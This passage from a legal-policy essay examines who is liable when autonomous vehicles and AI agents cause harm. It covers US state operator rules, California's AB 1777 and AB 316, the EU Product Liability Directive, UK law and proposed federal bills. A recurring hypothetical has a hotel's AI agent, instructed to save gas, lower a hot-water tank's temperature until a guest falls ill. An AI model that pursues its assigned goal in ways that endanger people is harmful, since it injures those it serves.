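California did have a definition of "operator" that might have covered Waymo. Under the Vehicle Code, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A company can be that person, although Waymo might have argued that the passenger engages the technology by starting the ride. But the definition applies only to the part of the code on autonomous vehicles, and the rule against U-turns is in another part. The police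 knew which company was responsible for the car but had no procedure for citing it.

### What Texas, Florida and California changed

Texas used to treat the owner of a driverless car as its operator, "solely for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, instead treats the driving system itself as the operator whenever it is engaged. But any citation goes to the car's owner or, for a commercial driverless service, to the company that holds the state's authorization.

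The two rules do not cover the same cars. The software is the operator in any car with an automated driving system, including a "Level 3" car, which drives itself but may need a human to take over. The citation rule covers only Levels 4 and 5, which need no human. If a Level 3 car speeds while driving itself, this section does not identify anyone to receive the ticket. A family that buys a Level 4 car, however, would be cited for mistakes in software it cannot change.

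Florida has moved in the same direction with less care. Justia's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) defined the operator as the person who caused the technology to engage, whether or not that person was in the car. The Florida Senate's current *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) deems the driving system to be the operator and does not name anyone to be cited in its place. The rule does not apply where "the context otherwise requires", so a court could still put a particular duty on the owner.

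These definitions could also affect injury claims. Florida's courts have long held a car's owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with his permission. If the driver is software, the owner might argue that software cannot be negligent. A Texas defendant could argue that the software is the operator for more than traffic compliance, because the legislature removed the word "solely" and made it the operator for purposes "including" traffic compliance. Neither argument should succeed, because both legislatures were writing traffic rules, but a sentence preserving injury claims would have ruled them out.

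Under California's AB 1777, a police officer who sees a violation by an autonomous vehicle can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer rather than the software. The notices began on 1 July 2026. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous.

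| Rule | Driver or operator | Who answers | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal equipment standards, as NHTSA read them for Google in 2016 | The software | The manufacturer | Certifying the car and fixing safety defects |
| Texas | The software | The owner or the authorization holder | Traffic citations, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Florida | The software | Nobody named in the section | Left open |
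| California | The person in the driver's seat or who engages the technology, for the autonomous-vehicle rules only | The manufacturer | Notices of noncompliance and restrictions on its permit |

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) is generous in saying that police can now "cite AV companies for moving violations". A human driver who makes an illegal U-turn pays a fine and can eventually lose his licence, but the notice police issue to an AV company has no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Police also do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation.

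Losing its permit is a greater threat to the manufacturer. Until April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it had acted against only two companies. One was Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. The DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet, hours or territory.

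The DMV soon used the new power to bar Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone. The company must show that its cars can handle such conditions before they can return to the freeways. The DMV did not have to prove that anyone at Waymo had been careless, and losing freeway access surely costs the company more than many traffic tickets would.

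A permit does less for someone injured by a robotaxi. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof of self-insurance to cover judgments for death, injury and property damage. The money to pay a judgment will probably be available, but the injured person has to win one first. A police notice may not help much, because under AB 1777 it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

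### AB 316 and the excuse it removes

A second statute, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), applies to AI of every kind, including the hotel's agent. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

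Legislators were mostly acting in advance. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, and its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's chatbot. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1. The only listed opponents were the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group. They accepted the aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Senators responded with an amendment on 2 September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). As enacted, the law preserves:

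- any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability"
- other evidence about the comparative fault "of any other person or entity"

In the hotel case, the manager can no longer tell a jury that the agent, not the hotel, is to blame for the illness because it turned down the tank by itself. He can still argue that the hotel took reasonable care, since the guest has to prove that it did not. He can also argue that she caught the disease elsewhere. Symptoms usually appear between two days and two weeks after exposure, and she may have visited a spa in that time. If the jury believes him on either point, she gets nothing from the hotel for negligence, even with AB 316 in force.

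The hotel can also argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent told to save gas would make the water dangerous. This comes close to the barred defence. The distinction seems to be that the hotel may not use the agent's autonomy as a defence in itself, but may use the agent's unpredictability to show what a careful hotel could have foreseen. Defence lawyers will presumably argue unpredictability, and judges will have to decide when that is really the barred defence.

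AB 316 probably matters most for causation. If a stranger had broken into the boiler room and turned the tank down, the hotel could have argued that the stranger's independent act broke the link between the hotel's conduct and the illness. An AI agent that chooses its own methods looks a little like that stranger, but AB 316 bars a defendant from presenting it as one. This helps only a guest who can prove that the hotel was careless, for example because it did not set a minimum temperature for the agent.

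The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told senators that the bill "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof" and called it a small step.

The hotel can also blame the developer, which can cost the guest money. In a California negligence case with several wrongdoers, each can be made to pay all of the victim's financial losses but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury awards the guest $400,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $600,000 for pain and suffering, and puts 40% of the fault on the hotel and 60% on a developer that has gone bankrupt. The hotel pays the $400,000 plus 40% of the $600,000, or $640,000, and the guest probably never receives the other $360,000.

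A lawyer might try to assign part of the fault to the agent by arguing that it is an "other entity". This argument should fail, as it would under the hacking statute, because courts read such phrases to mean bodies the law already recognises. Accepting it would also let defendants blame the AI again, which the legislature had just barred.

### Europe makes software a product

The European Union has gone further by changing what the injured person must prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under rules from 1985. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on the buyer's machine or on the developer's servers. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

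If the hotel were in Lisbon, the guest could sue the developer without proving that it had been careless. She would have to prove that the agent was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her illness. A court must take into account whether the product can keep learning after it is sold. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This addresses Andreas Matthias's example of the lift, whose maker could say that the machine had changed its own parameters.

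The directive also makes evidence easier to get. A court can order the developer to disclose what it knows about the agent, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the guest only has to show that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. If the developer is outside the EU, she can usually sue the importer or the developer's representative instead.

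Some of this still resembles a negligence case. A court would struggle to decide how safe people are entitled to expect a boiler agent to be without asking what a competent developer would have done. A developer may also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has excluded that defence. A maker of learning software may argue that nobody could have discovered in advance what its product would learn.

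The directive is also limited in scope. Only natural persons can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses, so a shop owner left with ten times too much stock could not claim. It applies to those who make and supply products, so claims against the hotel, which only used one, would fall under each country's ordinary fault law. The European Commission proposed a companion directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but dropped it in 2025.

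### Britain relies mostly on existing law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published a statement on how English private law deals with harm caused by AI. The statement applies existing law, under which an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself be liable. The taskforce's statements do not bind courts, but judges have taken its earlier ones on digital assets seriously.

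The hotel guest would be in much the same position under English law as under American law. She could sue the hotel or the developer for negligence, but could not hold the hotel liable as the agent's employer. Product liability is uncertain because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "goods" and electricity, and it is doubtful whether software delivered over the internet is either.

Parliament has already dealt with cars differently. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car that the government has listed as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim. Nobody has to prove that the software was defective or that a human was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so any argument over the software takes place after the victim has been paid, between two companies that can afford it. This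 works because car owners must buy insurance anyway, whereas nobody has to insure an agent that runs a boiler.

### Whether anyone must be at fault

Members of Congress have proposed both kinds of rule. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers for unsafe design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. A business that uses an AI system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The hotel did neither, so the guest would have to sue the developer. The bill would settle whether software is a product, but a design claim would still depend largely on whether the developer took reasonable care.

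Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would remove that requirement, so the guest would not have to show how a general-purpose model could have been designed differently. She would presumably still have to show that the agent's decision, and not the spa, had made her ill. By contrast, under the bill that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed on hacking by AI agents, liability would depend on whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable.

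One argument for strict liability is that the hotel saves on gas and the developer earns a fee, while the guest takes a risk she does not know about. If the hotel or the developer must pay for every injury, it has a reason to consider whether an agent should be running the boilers at all. Under negligence law, liability depends mostly on whether the hotel ran the agent carefully. Strict liability also spares the guest from having to argue about the agent's design when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The law already applies strict liability to people who use explosives or keep wild animals, because those activities remain dangerous even when people take care.

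But most AI agents do low-risk tasks such as sorting email, whereas a tiger is dangerous wherever it is kept. That is a good reason to limit strict liability to some uses or some injuries, as Paul Ohm proposed when he asked senators to apply it to death and serious injury.

Defenders of negligence reply that it already gives companies reason to be careful. The Senate Judiciary Committee made this argument in its analysis of AB 316, writing that potential liability motivates companies to invest in safety, testing and monitoring. The standard of care also rises with experience. Once a few hotels have had outbreaks like this one, any hotel that gives an agent control of its hot water without setting a minimum temperature will look careless. This is probably true, but the guests in the first few outbreaks would go uncompensated.

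A more serious objection is that strict liability could penalise driverless cars even if they are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions every year. According to the California State Assembly, companies reported 218 injury crashes involving autonomous vehicles between 2021 and June 2026, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These totals do not prove that autonomous vehicles are safer, because they drive far fewer miles than human drivers do. If they are safer, it seems perverse to make their owners pay for every injury the cars cause when human drivers pay only for injuries caused by their own carelessness.

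How much this matters depends on how much safer the cars are. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people over some distance, and 70 of them can prove the driver was careless. Driverless cars injure 40 people over the same distance, and only 10 can prove that a person at the company was careless. Under negligence law, the company pays those 10 and the other 30 get nothing. Under strict liability it pays all 40, which is fewer than the 70 human drivers must pay. But if the driverless cars injured 80 people, the company would have to pay all 80, more than human drivers pay, even though its cars are safer. Strict liability therefore discourages a small improvement in safety much more than a large one.

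A court could also take a middle course by judging the software's conduct as if a human had done the same job, and holding the company that used it liable if that conduct fell short. This is close to the objective standard that Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour. The guest would win, because no competent engineer would keep a hotel's hot water at 110°F. This rule fits the responsibility gap almost exactly, since the company pays when it would have paid for a human's mistake and not otherwise. The court would not have to decide what the software intended or what anyone at the hotel knew.

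A human standard of care fits less well where software can do what people cannot. A Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica braked hard before the impact, and *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the company as saying that this greatly reduced the car's speed. If an attentive human would have hit the child harder, Waymo would probably not be negligent by a human standard, even if a better program could have stopped in time. A jury might reasonably expect more of a computer that never gets tired or looks at its phone, but the jury would then need another measure of how well a computer should drive. Under strict liability, Waymo would pay for the child's treatment without anyone having to decide on that measure.
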